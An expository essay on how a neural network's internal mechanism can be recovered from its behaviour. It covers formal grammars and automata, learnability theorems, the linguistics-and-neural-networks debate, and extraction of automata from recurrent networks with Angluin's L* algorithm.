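# Recovering a neural network's mechanism from its behaviour: queries, proofs, probes and interventions

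## What it means to recover a mechanism

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with many numbers set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives for particular inputs, including any probabilities it assigns, and anyone who can run the network can observe it. Its mechanism is the series of internal steps that turns inputs into outputs, which cannot be read directly from its behaviour. Recovering the mechanism means working out those steps from evidence, which may be behaviour alone or may include the numbers inside the network. Language is now a main testing ground for this work because linguists and computer scientists already have exact descriptions of many patterns that a network might learn.

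### Networks and language models

A network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), distinguishes weights from biases, a second kind of trained number, but people often call both "weights". Llama 3.1 405B, the book's example of scale, has 405 billion such numbers.

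A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the opening "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

Two designs matter for what follows, the recurrent network and the transformer. A recurrent network handles text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at each word, so whatever it uses from earlier in the text has to fit into that list. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, turns every token into a vector (also a list of numbers) instead of keeping one running list. It passes the vectors through a series of blocks, where an operation called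 attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sport and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

### Languages, grammars and automata

A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a formal language is a precisely defined set of strings: one *a* followed by any number of *b*'s, for example, which gives *a*, *ab*, *abb* and so on. A grammar is a finite set of rules that describes such a set, even an infinite one; the two rules S → *a* and S → S*b* describe the set just mentioned. (Two grammars can agree on the strings and still assign them different structures, which is the difference between weak and strong equivalence.)

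A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, defines the deterministic kind by five items: an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol, and a set of accepting states. The machine processes a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if the machine finishes in an accepting state. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) notes that two states are enough for PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. The machine changes state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

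No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings that have some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, because the number of *a*'s can exceed what its states can track. A context-free grammar can describe this language. Each rule in such a grammar rewrites a single symbol, regardless of what surrounds it. Two rules are enough here, S → *a*S*b* and S → ε, where ε is the empty string. Applying the first rule twice and then the second yields *aabb*.

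The Dyck language is the language of correctly nested brackets. With one type of bracket, (()) belongs to it and )(() does not (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). With several types, each closing bracket must also match the most recent bracket still open, so ([]) belongs and ([)] does not. The grammar needs S → SS, S → ε, and one rule for each type that puts a matching pair around an S. Merrill cites a 1963 theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger that every context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck language by keeping only the strings that a certain finite automaton accepts, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. This is why researchers often use brackets as a stand-in for the nesting of clauses in sentences.

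English has no complete grammar of this sort to check a network against, so linguists test models with minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". BLiMP is a large collection of these pairs. The corresponding tool for the inside of a network is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations.

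### The function, the weights and the algorithm

"Recovering" a network can mean recovering its function, its weights or its algorithm. Recovering the function means knowing the network's output for every input. Recovering the weights means knowing their numerical values. Recovering the algorithm means knowing which intermediate results the network computes, in what order, and how it uses them.

The function a program computes does not determine its algorithm, as two ways of sorting a list show. Given the list 5, 2, 8, 1, mergesort cuts it in half, sorts the halves into 2, 5 and 1, 8, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, say the 5 at the front, puts the smaller items (2, 1) on one side and the larger (8) on the other, and treats each side in the same way. Both return 1, 2, 5, 8, and both sort every other list of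 numbers correctly, so their outputs never differ. Their running times can differ, however. On 1,000 different numbers already in order, quicksort with the front item as pivot makes 499,500 comparisons and mergesort makes fewer than 10,000. But running time is evidence beyond the function itself, and it reveals little about a transformer's algorithm, since a standard transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

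*Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Yanofsky, 2010) maps programs to algorithms and algorithms to functions. If Ann and Bob each write a mergesort, their different programs implement the same algorithm. Mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms that compute the same function. Each step discards information, and even the function that always returns zero has infinitely many programs.

A network's weights and design together determine the function it computes, but different weights can produce the same function. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) points out that, given a recurrent network, one can construct another with different weights among its hidden units and the same outputs. The easiest way is to swap two hidden units along with all their connections, which rearranges the weights and changes nothing else. A list of 405 billion weights also isn't the kind of algorithm anyone wants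 to recover, even though it contains everything needed to find one.

The algorithm is also the least well defined of these targets. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise criterion captures the ordinary notion of sameness. For example, Euclid's method can find the greatest common divisor of 21 and 6 by division or by subtraction. With division, 21 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 6, and 6 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is 3. With subtraction, 21 is reduced to 15, then 9, then 3, and 6 is then reduced to 3. Most mathematicians would call both "the Euclidean algorithm", although a child who can subtract but not divide could carry out only the second.

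Their quicksort example is harder to dismiss. Using the median of three items as the pivot hardly looks like a new algorithm. But as the number of items grows from three to five to seven and beyond, the pivot eventually becomes the median of the whole list, and finding it takes about as much work as sorting. Yet no single increase produces a different algorithm. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on why one is asking. They deliberately consider only deterministic algorithms that do a bounded amount of work at each step and do not interact with anything outside while they run. A wider class would only make the problem harder. A claim to have found "the" algorithm inside a network therefore seems incomplete unless it states which differences count.

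### Marr's levels

Much of the writing on networks describes these distinctions in terms taken from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explanations at three levels, which Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, illustrates with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it applies to them, for instance Arabic numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The implementational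 level covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and a register adds with wires and transistors.

The function is thus the "what" half of Marr's computational level, and the algorithm sits one level down. The weights are harder to place. Keller and Eisenmann observe that in one sense a language model is already understood at every level, since engineers understand the chips, the software specifies every matrix multiplication, and the developers chose the training objective. Yet models have abilities that nobody predicted from the objective, the data and the architecture. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places weights and units at the implementation level, where a neuroscientist would place neurons, and keeps the algorithmic level for the representations and processes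 that a model acquires in training. This reading is more useful here because the chips are interchangeable and the matrix multiplications are common to all transformers of a given design, so neither can explain why one trained model differs from another.

Connecting the two lower levels is a separate problem. *Generative grammar, neural networks, and the implementational mapping problem*, a reply to the linguist Pater's proposal for closer ties between grammatical theory and network research, asks what would justify saying that a trained network implements a given grammar. A network that scores well on the phenomenon in question might have learned that grammar in another notation, an approximation to it, or a solution that the linguist's theory does not allow.

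Marr thought that behaviour could be used to distinguish algorithms, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Experiments on human perception convinced Marr and his collaborator Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, and supported their second. Two programs that check whether brackets are balanced give a simpler example. One adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and accepts if the total never drops below zero and ends at zero. The other puts each opening bracket on a stack and removes it when its matching closing bracket arrives. The programs always agree on round brackets, but when square brackets are included, the counting program accepts ([)] and the stack program rejects it. This kind of inference works only if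 the candidates behave differently on some input, and mergesort and quicksort do not.

### What the investigator can get at

How much anyone can recover depends on the access they have. The most limited kind is a fixed sample of inputs and outputs, with no way to request more. Merrill notes that one can always build an automaton to fit such a sample by giving each string its own path through the states, but that automaton does not generalise to new strings. A natural remedy is to look for the smallest automaton that fits, but this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the sample's size.

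An investigator who can choose the queries is better off, because they can ask about the most useful strings. In formal language theory, an investigator making a membership query submits a string and learns whether the language contains it. In an equivalence query, they submit an automaton and receive either confirmation that it is correct or a string that it classifies wrongly. Merrill reports that, with both kinds of query, finding the smallest automaton for the language takes only polynomial time.

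Full access to a neural network means having its weights, and with them every activation on every input. A researcher can run a sentence through the network, record what each unit computed, change one value and run the sentence again. No neuroscientist can record and alter a living brain this completely. But as Ku and colleagues point out, companies keep the weights and training data of many leading systems to themselves, which leaves outsiders in roughly the position of psychologists before modern tools for recording from the brain.

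### Why it matters, and four views

Different mechanisms could let a system pass the same tests but give different outputs on untested inputs. If two systems agreed on every possible input, the choice between them would matter for efficiency, or for what happens when someone modifies them, but not for predicting outputs. Testers, however, never try every possible input. In *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a set of university lecture slides, Mueller (2026) describes a toy classifier that is just a short list of keywords. It correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, but it also labels "The movie was not great" positive. Ku and colleagues describe a real case from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. When asked to count the letters in a list, the model was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time if it was 29, presumably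 because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A tester who used only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that the model could count.

Researchers disagree about what it takes to rule such explanations out. Huang (2025), in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, separates behavioural analysis from methods that examine a model's internal structure, such as probing and causal intervention. Together with the older tradition of proofs about grammars and automata, these approaches give four views. The formal view is that researchers understand a mechanism when they can prove what a system with that mechanism will do on every input of a given kind. The behavioural view is that enough well-chosen queries will identify the machine without anyone looking inside it. The representational view is that researchers should use probes to find out what information the activations carry, such as a word's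 part of speech or its place in the sentence's structure. The causal view is that a part of the network belongs to the mechanism only if intervening on it, by deliberately changing it, alters the output as the proposed algorithm predicts.

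## The formal view: a mechanism is understood when its properties can be proved

Researchers who take the formal view want proofs that cover every input. Their methods are often called "proof-theoretic", a term with both a narrow and a broad sense.

In the narrow sense, a derivation in a grammar is itself a proof. Joachim Lambek's 1958 calculus treats the categories of words as logical formulas. "Cat" has the category N, for noun. "The" has the category NP/N because it forms a noun phrase with a noun to its right, and "sleeps" has NP\S because it forms a sentence with a noun phrase to its left. From "the" and "cat" we infer an NP, and from that NP and "sleeps" we infer an S, which proves that "the cat sleeps" is a sentence. Fernando Pereira and David Warren brought the idea to computer parsing in 1983 under the name "parsing as deduction". The rule S → NP VP becomes the inference that if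 words 1 and 2 form a noun phrase and word 3 forms a verb phrase, then words 1 to 3 form a sentence. Such a parser searches for a proof and returns a tree that records it.

The broad sense includes theorems about a whole grammar, especially about which strings it generates. A derivation shows that one string belongs to the language, but it cannot show that the grammar never produces an unwanted string, which linguists also need to know. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, quotes Noam Chomsky's requirement in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that a grammar generate all the grammatical sequences of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. The two parts of this requirement need separate proofs, even when the grammar has only two rules.

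### A complete proof for a small grammar

The grammar S → *a*S*b* | *ab* (the bar separates two rules for the same symbol) generates exactly the strings *aⁿbⁿ* with n ≥ 1, that is, *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on. The proof is by induction on the number of rule applications in the derivation.

To prove "none", we first show that any derivation from S that takes k steps and leaves no S produces *aᵏbᵏ*. For k = 1, the only possible rule is S → *ab*, which gives *a¹b¹*. Next, we assume the claim holds for k steps and consider a derivation of k + 1 steps. Its first step must be S → *a*S*b*, because S → *ab* would end the derivation. By assumption, the remaining k steps turn the inner S into *aᵏbᵏ*, so the whole string is *aᵏ⁺¹bᵏ⁺¹*. The claim therefore holds for one step, hence for two, hence for three, and so on.

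Proving that the grammar generates all the strings *aⁿbⁿ* is easier. Applying S → *a*S*b* n − 1 times and then S → *ab* once derives *aⁿbⁿ*. The argument also shows that every derivation of *aⁿbⁿ* takes exactly n steps and applies the rules in the same order, so each string has only one tree. A tester who generated the first million strings and checked them all would have good evidence about the strings, but could not rule out an exception at string 1,000,001.

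### Same strings, different trees

A second grammar has the rules S → *a*B and B → S*b* | *b*. S first becomes *a*B, and B then becomes S*b* or *b*. Each pair of steps therefore replaces S with *a*S*b* or *ab*, as a single step does in the first grammar. The same induction works with 2k steps in place of k, so this grammar also generates exactly *aⁿbⁿ*.

The trees differ, however. For *aabb*, the first grammar builds [*a* [*a b*] *b*], with the inner *ab* as a unit between an *a* and a *b*. The second groups the last three symbols, *abb*, into a unit of type B, which the first grammar never does.

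These two grammars are weakly equivalent, because they generate the same strings, but not strongly equivalent, because they give those strings different structures. *Learning Trees from Strings* (Clark, 2013) defines strong equivalence precisely for context-free grammars. The two grammars must be isomorphic, which means that renaming the nonterminals (the symbols that rules rewrite, such as S and B) turns one set of rules into the other. That is impossible here because one grammar has a single nonterminal and the other has two.

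The structure a grammar assigns to a string matters most when the string's meaning depends on it. The rules E → E − N | N and E → N − E | N, where N is any numeral, generate the same subtraction sums. But the first groups 8 − 4 − 2 as (8 − 4) − 2, which is 2, and the second groups it as 8 − (4 − 2), which is 6. Clark points out that linguists care mainly about the structures a speaker's grammar assigns, yet have little or no direct evidence about them. They can observe the strings, and they have intuitions about what the strings mean. A proof that a grammar generates the right strings therefore establishes which function it computes, but not which algorithm it uses.

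### The minimal automaton

Much of this gap can be closed for finite automata. The languages they accept are called regular, and a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode established in the late 1950s gives each regular language a standard machine. Two strings u and v are interchangeable for a language if, for every string w, uw belongs to the language exactly when vw does. This sorts all strings into classes. By the theorem, a language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest deterministic automaton for the language then has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states.

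In the language of strings of *a*'s and *b*'s with an even number of *a*'s, the strings *b* and *aa* are interchangeable. Both contain an even number of *a*'s, so adding the same continuation to each leaves either both in the language or both outside it. The strings *a* and *aa* are not interchangeable, because with nothing added, *aa* is in the language and *a* is not. Strings therefore fall into two classes, those with an even number of *a*'s so far and those with an odd number, so the minimal automaton is the two-state machine for PARITY, with *a* in place of 1 and *b* in place of 0.

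An automaton that reaches the same state after u and after v must treat every continuation of the two alike. Strings from different classes therefore need different states, so an automaton for the language has at least as many states as there are classes. An automaton with exactly that many has one state for each class. It is unique because its transitions are also fixed: from the class of u, the symbol *a* must lead to the class of u*a*. The theorem also proves that no finite automaton accepts *aⁿbⁿ*, because the strings *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on each need a different number of *b*'s to complete them and so fall into different classes.

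This is the closest that formal language theory comes to recovering a mechanism from behaviour, and investigators who can choose their queries can find the minimal automaton efficiently. But the automaton is unique only if the machine is assumed to be minimal, and behaviour cannot support that assumption. For example, a machine that counts *a*'s in fours, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accepts in states 0 and 2 will accept exactly the strings with an even number of *a*'s. Its behaviour leads to the two-state automaton, which describes the language correctly but not the machine's internal states.

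Clark's second reservation is that recovering a finite automaton gives no information about the nested groupings that interest linguists. In a finite automaton every string has one structure, and it always branches to the right, with each symbol attached to everything that follows it.

### Why context-free grammars have no standard form

Context-free grammars have no such standard form. Weak equivalence is undecidable for them, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair. Particular pairs can still have easy proofs, as the two grammars for *aⁿbⁿ* do. Isomorphism is decidable, because a computer can try every way of matching up the nonterminals. Some questions about recurrent networks are also undecidable.

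Together these facts rule out a general counterpart to the minimal automaton for context-free grammars. Suppose a procedure could convert every context-free grammar into a canonical one, the same for all grammars with the same language. We could then decide whether two grammars were weakly equivalent by converting both and checking whether the results were isomorphic. But weak equivalence is undecidable, so no such procedure exists.

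In the usual model of language learning, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner sees the strings of a language one at a time, with every string eventually appearing, and proposes a grammar after each. It succeeds if from some point on its proposal is correct and never changes. In what Clark calls strong learning, "correct" means isomorphic to the target grammar. Strong learning is impossible for any class that contains two non-isomorphic grammars for the same language, because any sequence of strings from one could also have come from the other. The class of all context-free grammars contains infinitely many non-isomorphic grammars for every non-empty context-free language. Examples labelled "ungrammatical" would not help, and neither would the probabilities of the strings, because infinitely many different probabilistic context-free grammars can define the same distribution.

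### Recovering trees from strings

Clark avoids this problem by restricting the class of grammars so that it contains only one for each language. The languages are substitutable, which means that if two strings share one context, they can replace each other in every context. Clark groups strings that share all their contexts, and calls a group prime if it is not simply the result of joining strings from two other groups. The canonical grammar has a nonterminal for each prime group and a start symbol.

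The language *aⁿcbⁿ* with n ≥ 0 is an example. Its strings *c*, *acb*, *aacbb* and so on can all replace one another, so they form one group, C. The strings *a* and *b* each form a group of their own, A and B. These three groups are prime. The string *aa* also has its own group, but that group is just A followed by A, so it gets no nonterminal. The grammar's rules are then C → ACB, C → *c*, A → *a* and B → *b*, plus a rule that takes the start symbol to C. The rule C → AACBB is also true of the language, but Clark excludes it because the ACB inside it already makes a C, and using it would flatten the tree.

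An earlier algorithm, which Clark and Rémi Eyraud published in 2007, learns the strings of such languages but not their trees. It converges to a small grammar if it starts with *c* and *acb*, but if it starts with *acb* and *aacbb*, it converges to a larger one that gives *aacbb* every possible binary-branching tree. Both grammars generate the right strings, and the order of the examples determines which one it learns. The 2013 algorithm uses the earlier one as its first stage, then computes the groups, finds the primes and builds the canonical grammar. Clark proves that it converges to the same grammar whatever the order of the examples, and that each step takes polynomial time. The strings *c* and *acb* are enough for it to learn the grammar of *aⁿcbⁿ*.

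Given formulas of propositional logic such as (¬A) and (A ∧ B), the algorithm produced a grammar that treats "A ∧" as a single unit of the same type as "¬", because either can stand between an opening bracket and a formula. Logic textbooks normally treat A, ∧ and B as three separate parts, so if a textbook grammar had produced the formulas, the algorithm would have returned the right strings with the wrong trees. The theorem guarantees success only when the source grammar is in the canonical class.

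English is well outside that class, because "tired" and "Ann" can both complete "She is", but "Ann left" is a sentence and "tired left" is not. Later work relaxes the conditions. Clark's *Strong Learning of Probabilistic Tree Adjoining Grammars* summarises a 2020 result with Nathanaël Fijalkow, an algorithm that converges to the right grammar and probabilities given only a sample of strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar that meets certain structural conditions. Clark's *Beyond Chomsky Normal Form* (2021) extends this to grammars whose trees need not be binary branching, and Clark has a similar theorem for some multiple context-free grammars, a richer type that can describe dependencies that cross instead of nesting. So behaviour alone can determine structure if the source is known in advance to belong to a suitable class, but nobody knows this for a human speaker or a trained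 network.

### What the proofs depend on

The induction for *aⁿbⁿ* worked because the grammar has discrete rules. Each step allowed only two moves, so checking two cases covered everything. The grammar is also a finite description of an infinite set, and its two rules are short enough for a person to hold in mind. Finally, the objects in the proof contain smaller objects of the same kind. A derivation of k + 1 steps contains one of k steps, which let the assumption about short derivations carry over to longer ones. Clark's correctness proofs also use induction, on the length of a derivation and on the length of a rule.

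Linguistic theories do not automatically have these features. Graf (2026), a computational syntactician, concedes to critics of Minimalism, the current form of Chomsky's programme, that its published papers often need a fair amount of interpretation. Researchers have to make an analysis exact before they can prove anything about it.

Some properties of neural networks can also be proved. Pater traces both traditions to 1957, when Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a first report on the perceptron, a simple network. In Pater's example, a single output unit receives 1 or 0 for "black" and 1 or 0 for "star", multiplies each by a weight, and switches on if the sum exceeds 0.5. No choice of weights makes it switch on for things that are black or star-shaped but stay off for things that are both. To respond to a black diamond it needs a weight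 above 0.5 on "black", and to respond to a white star it needs a weight above 0.5 on "star". A black star then scores more than 1 and switches the unit on as well. This argument covers every perceptron of that design. There is also a proof that Rosenblatt's training procedure always finds suitable weights if there are any. An extra layer of units between input and output solves the black-or-star problem, but Rosenblatt's procedure does not work for networks with such a layer, so the guarantee does not cover them.

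### The same demand made of networks

In a 2019 article in *Language*, Pater argued that linguistics and neural network research should come together again. Generative linguists had long held that children must be born with a rich universal grammar, since the sentences they hear seem too few and too ambiguous to learn from otherwise. Pater thought that the learning abilities of modern networks especially threatened this argument, and that a successful theory of learning from realistic data would have a neural component, though probably one with structured representations as well. The journal published replies with the article, and several respondents asked how anyone would know what such a network had learned.

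Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz replied that a network's success does not show that it learned without built-in assumptions. Every learner that goes beyond its examples has a bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations to others that fit equally well. The bias of Clark's learner is written into the definition of its class, where anyone can inspect it. A network's bias lies somewhere in its design and training procedure, and researchers who have not identified it may assume there is none. As Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) put it in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." They cite a 2020 experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers and recurrent networks with attention apparently inferred the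 hierarchical rule. Recurrent networks without attention and convolutional networks (which look at fixed windows of the input) inferred the linear one. The data were the same, so the difference must have come from the networks.

A body of theorems supports this. Heinz (2011) describes a consensus that feasible learning requires a restricted and structured space of hypotheses. A 2007 result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi is an apparent exception. Their ideal learner can learn any computable language, but Kodner and colleagues point out that it has to succeed only on examples from computable probability distributions, and that it performs calculations no computer can carry out. The theorems establish that a network that learns from feasible amounts of data has some restriction, but not that the restriction resembles universal grammar, so Pater's challenge still stands on that question.

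Ewan Dunbar's reply, *Generative grammar, neural networks, and the implementational mapping problem*, concerned the gap between grammar and network raised earlier in connection with Marr's levels. A linguist who trains a network to find out whether a learner could acquire tree structures ends up with a long sequence of numbers and no agreed way to tell whether it encodes trees. Feedforward networks can approximate any function as closely as one likes, so in principle they can implement any grammar. Dunbar wanted a mapping that would establish whether every setting of the weights that training can reach corresponds to, or approximates, a grammar that the linguistic theory permits, and whether the network can represent every grammar that the theory permits. Without such a mapping, a theorem about the grammar can't be assumed to hold for the network.

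Kodner and colleagues were answering Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that large language models are themselves theories of language. They object that prediction is not explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's system did when it was new, but it wrongly had the planets move around the Earth. A neural network can predict the paths of three bodies attracting one another, a problem with no general formula, but no physicist proposes to replace the theory of gravity with that network. Their example from language is agreement. A syntactic theory in which verbs agree with their subjects through sentence structure explains why "she walks" is right and "she walk" is wrong, and it also predicts that no language makes the verb agree with whichever noun comes third. A language model may give "she walks" the higher probability, but we can't predict anything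 about other languages from that preference alone.

The physics comparison is less decisive than it looks, because in linguistics the two sides disagree about the laws themselves. Physicists had the laws of gravity before anyone trained a network on orbits, so they could see that the network added nothing to them. A network that learned grammatical agreement without a built-in constraint could show that a theory included unnecessary assumptions, though the network would not itself be a theory of agreement.

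### Linzen's answer

In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, part of the same 2019 exchange, Linzen proposed studying a network as linguists and psychologists study a person, using experiments rather than proofs to rule out simpler explanations one at a time. English questions show why this matters. In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman found that a recurrent network preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", as someone who knew the structural rule would. But a model that predicts each word only from the one before it has the same preference, because "who is" is far more common than "who crying".

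McCoy, Frank and Linzen therefore designed a stricter test in 2018. They trained recurrent networks to turn statements such as "My walrus can giggle" into questions such as "Can my walrus giggle?" That pair fits both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where the first yields the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" The researchers left such sentences out of the training data and used them as the test. Some of the networks moved the correct auxiliary, although their design did not restrict them to structural rules. Linzen concluded that the networks did better than one would expect if an innate constraint were strictly necessary, but that they also made mistakes that children do not. Networks that received the sentence's syntax tree as part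 of their input learned the rule well, and their errors were consistent with children's.

Linzen conceded much of Rawski and Heinz's point, acknowledging that networks that differed only in the equation for updating the hidden state generalised in surprisingly different ways, that the biases of most designs remained poorly characterised, and that a fully interpretable account of them might not be possible. Later work found that the training objective matters too. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say the 2018 networks learned the linear rule, a less favourable description than Linzen's. They report that Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) obtained the hierarchical rule from the same training data with a different and more realistic objective.

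Futrell and Mahowald agree with the formal camp that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and that linguistics has the best available description of what speakers know. They disagree with those who argue that a network trained on strings can represent only facts about strings. Clark's theorems show that a learner can recover trees from strings alone, which supports Futrell and Mahowald. They consider it an empirical question whether a particular network has done the same, to be answered with behavioural tests, probes and interventions.

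## The behavioural view: enough questions reveal the machine

Two bodies of theorems support the behavioural view that enough well-chosen queries will identify a machine. The first shows that an investigator can find the states of a finite automaton from yes-or-no answers. The second shows that a network's numerical outputs can sometimes reveal its weights.

### What examples alone cannot settle

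In the 1967 model described in the previous section, the learner cannot choose questions and only sees strings from the language. Gold proved that no learner in this model can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. This result is the first argument for letting the learner choose questions.

To see why, suppose the infinite language consists of *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. An opponent shows the learner *a* again and again. If that went on for ever, the language would be {*a*}, so a successful learner must propose {*a*} at some point. The opponent then repeats *aa* until the learner proposes {*a*, *aa*}, moves on to *aaa*, and so on. Every string of *a*'s eventually appears, so the learner should settle on the infinite language, but its proposal changes infinitely often. A learner that jumps to the infinite language early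 avoids this problem but fails on a finite language, because no string from the finite language can show that the proposal is too large.

Finite automata can accept any finite language and many infinite ones, so no method that uses only accepted strings can identify all of them. Labelled examples remove this obstacle. If the learner eventually sees every string labelled as accepted or rejected, it can list the automata from smallest to largest and always propose the first that fits the examples so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong automaton listed before the right one, and the proposal stops changing. But the learner cannot tell when it has reached that point, and finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is the NP-hard problem from the first section.

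### Learning an automaton by asking

An investigator who picks the strings can avoid that search. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the minimal automaton for any regular language from questions about single strings (membership queries) and whole automata (equivalence queries). The investigator records the answers in an observation table, where each row stands for a string, each column stands for an ending, and each entry holds the answer for the string followed by the ending (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*). If two rows differ, their strings must lead to different states, by the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

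Take the strings of *a*'s and *b*'s with an even number of *a*'s. The table starts with one column, for the empty ending ε, and one row, for the empty string, which belongs to the language because it has zero *a*'s. The investigator then asks about each one-letter extension. The string *b* belongs, so its row matches the first one. The string *a* does not, so it must lead to a new state, and the investigator asks about its extensions *aa* and *ab* as well. The table now looks like this:

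| String | Followed by ε | State |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | even |
| *a* | no | odd |
| *b* | yes | even |
| *aa* | yes | even |
| *ab* | no | odd |

The table is now closed, meaning that every extension matches a row that already stands for a state, so it gives all the transitions. Reading *a* switches the machine between "even" and "odd", and reading *b* leaves the state unchanged. This is the two-state machine from the previous section, and an equivalence query confirms it after five membership queries.

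Other languages need counterexamples. Suppose a string belongs to the language when its number of *a*'s is divisible by three. The strings *a*, *aa* and *ab* all get the answer "no", so the table closes too early, with two states, and the proposed automaton rejects every string that contains an *a*. The equivalence query then returns a counterexample such *as* *aaa*, and the investigator adds a column for its ending *a*. Now the rows for *a* and *aa* differ, because *aa* followed by *a* belongs to the language and *a* followed by *a* does not. That gives the third state, and the next proposal is correct.

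Different rows correspond to different states of the minimal automaton, so L* never builds an automaton with more states than necessary, and each counterexample adds at least one state. If the minimal automaton has n states, the investigator needs at most n equivalence queries, and the total work grows polynomially with n and the length of the counterexamples.

The weak point is the equivalence query, because a real network only gives outputs for particular inputs. Suppose a machine accepts every string with an even number of *a*'s, plus one secret 20-letter string with an odd number. An investigator limited to membership queries may have to try all 524,288 strings of that length with an odd number of *a*'s. A limit on the machine's size helps in principle, because if two automata with m and n states are not equivalent, they must disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 letters. An investigator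 who has a two-state hypothesis and knows that the machine has at most 10 states therefore has to check only the 2,047 strings of up to 10 letters. If the limit is 100 states, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings to check.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks they had trained to accept or reject strings. They answered membership queries by running the network. They thought an exact equivalence query was probably intractable, so they approximated it with a second, cruder automaton built from the network's hidden states.

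To build the crude automaton, the researchers divided the space of possible hidden states into regions and treated each region as a single state, starting with just one region. Whenever the crude automaton and L*'s proposed automaton classified a string differently, they ran the string through the network. If the network's classification differed from that of L*'s automaton, the string was a counterexample. If it differed from the crude automaton's, they split a region. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. But the two automata can match each other while both are wrong about the network.

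The method often worked well on small languages. The researchers trained a network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages over 0 and 1, and extracted the right automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, the extracted automaton recognised exactly the language in the training data.

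Some of the networks with perfect test scores had learned the wrong language. One was supposed to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds Weiss and colleagues found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A network for strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them, accepted "aca11". A third network had a perfect score on about 44,700 strings of letters and brackets but accepted another string with unbalanced brackets.

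These discoveries only partly support the behavioural view. Anyone can confirm from the output alone that the network accepts "25.net", but the researchers found that string by reading hidden states. They also tried a purely behavioural version, which searched for counterexamples among up to 1,000 random strings of each length. In 400 seconds it found no counterexample for the email network apart from the starting example they had supplied. For one of the bracket networks, it produced an automaton that handles brackets nested two deep, while the version that read hidden states reached a depth of eight. Random sampling is a crude way to ask questions, though. A person who suspected that the network was ignoring the @ sign could have tested that directly, but L* does not supply that suspicion.

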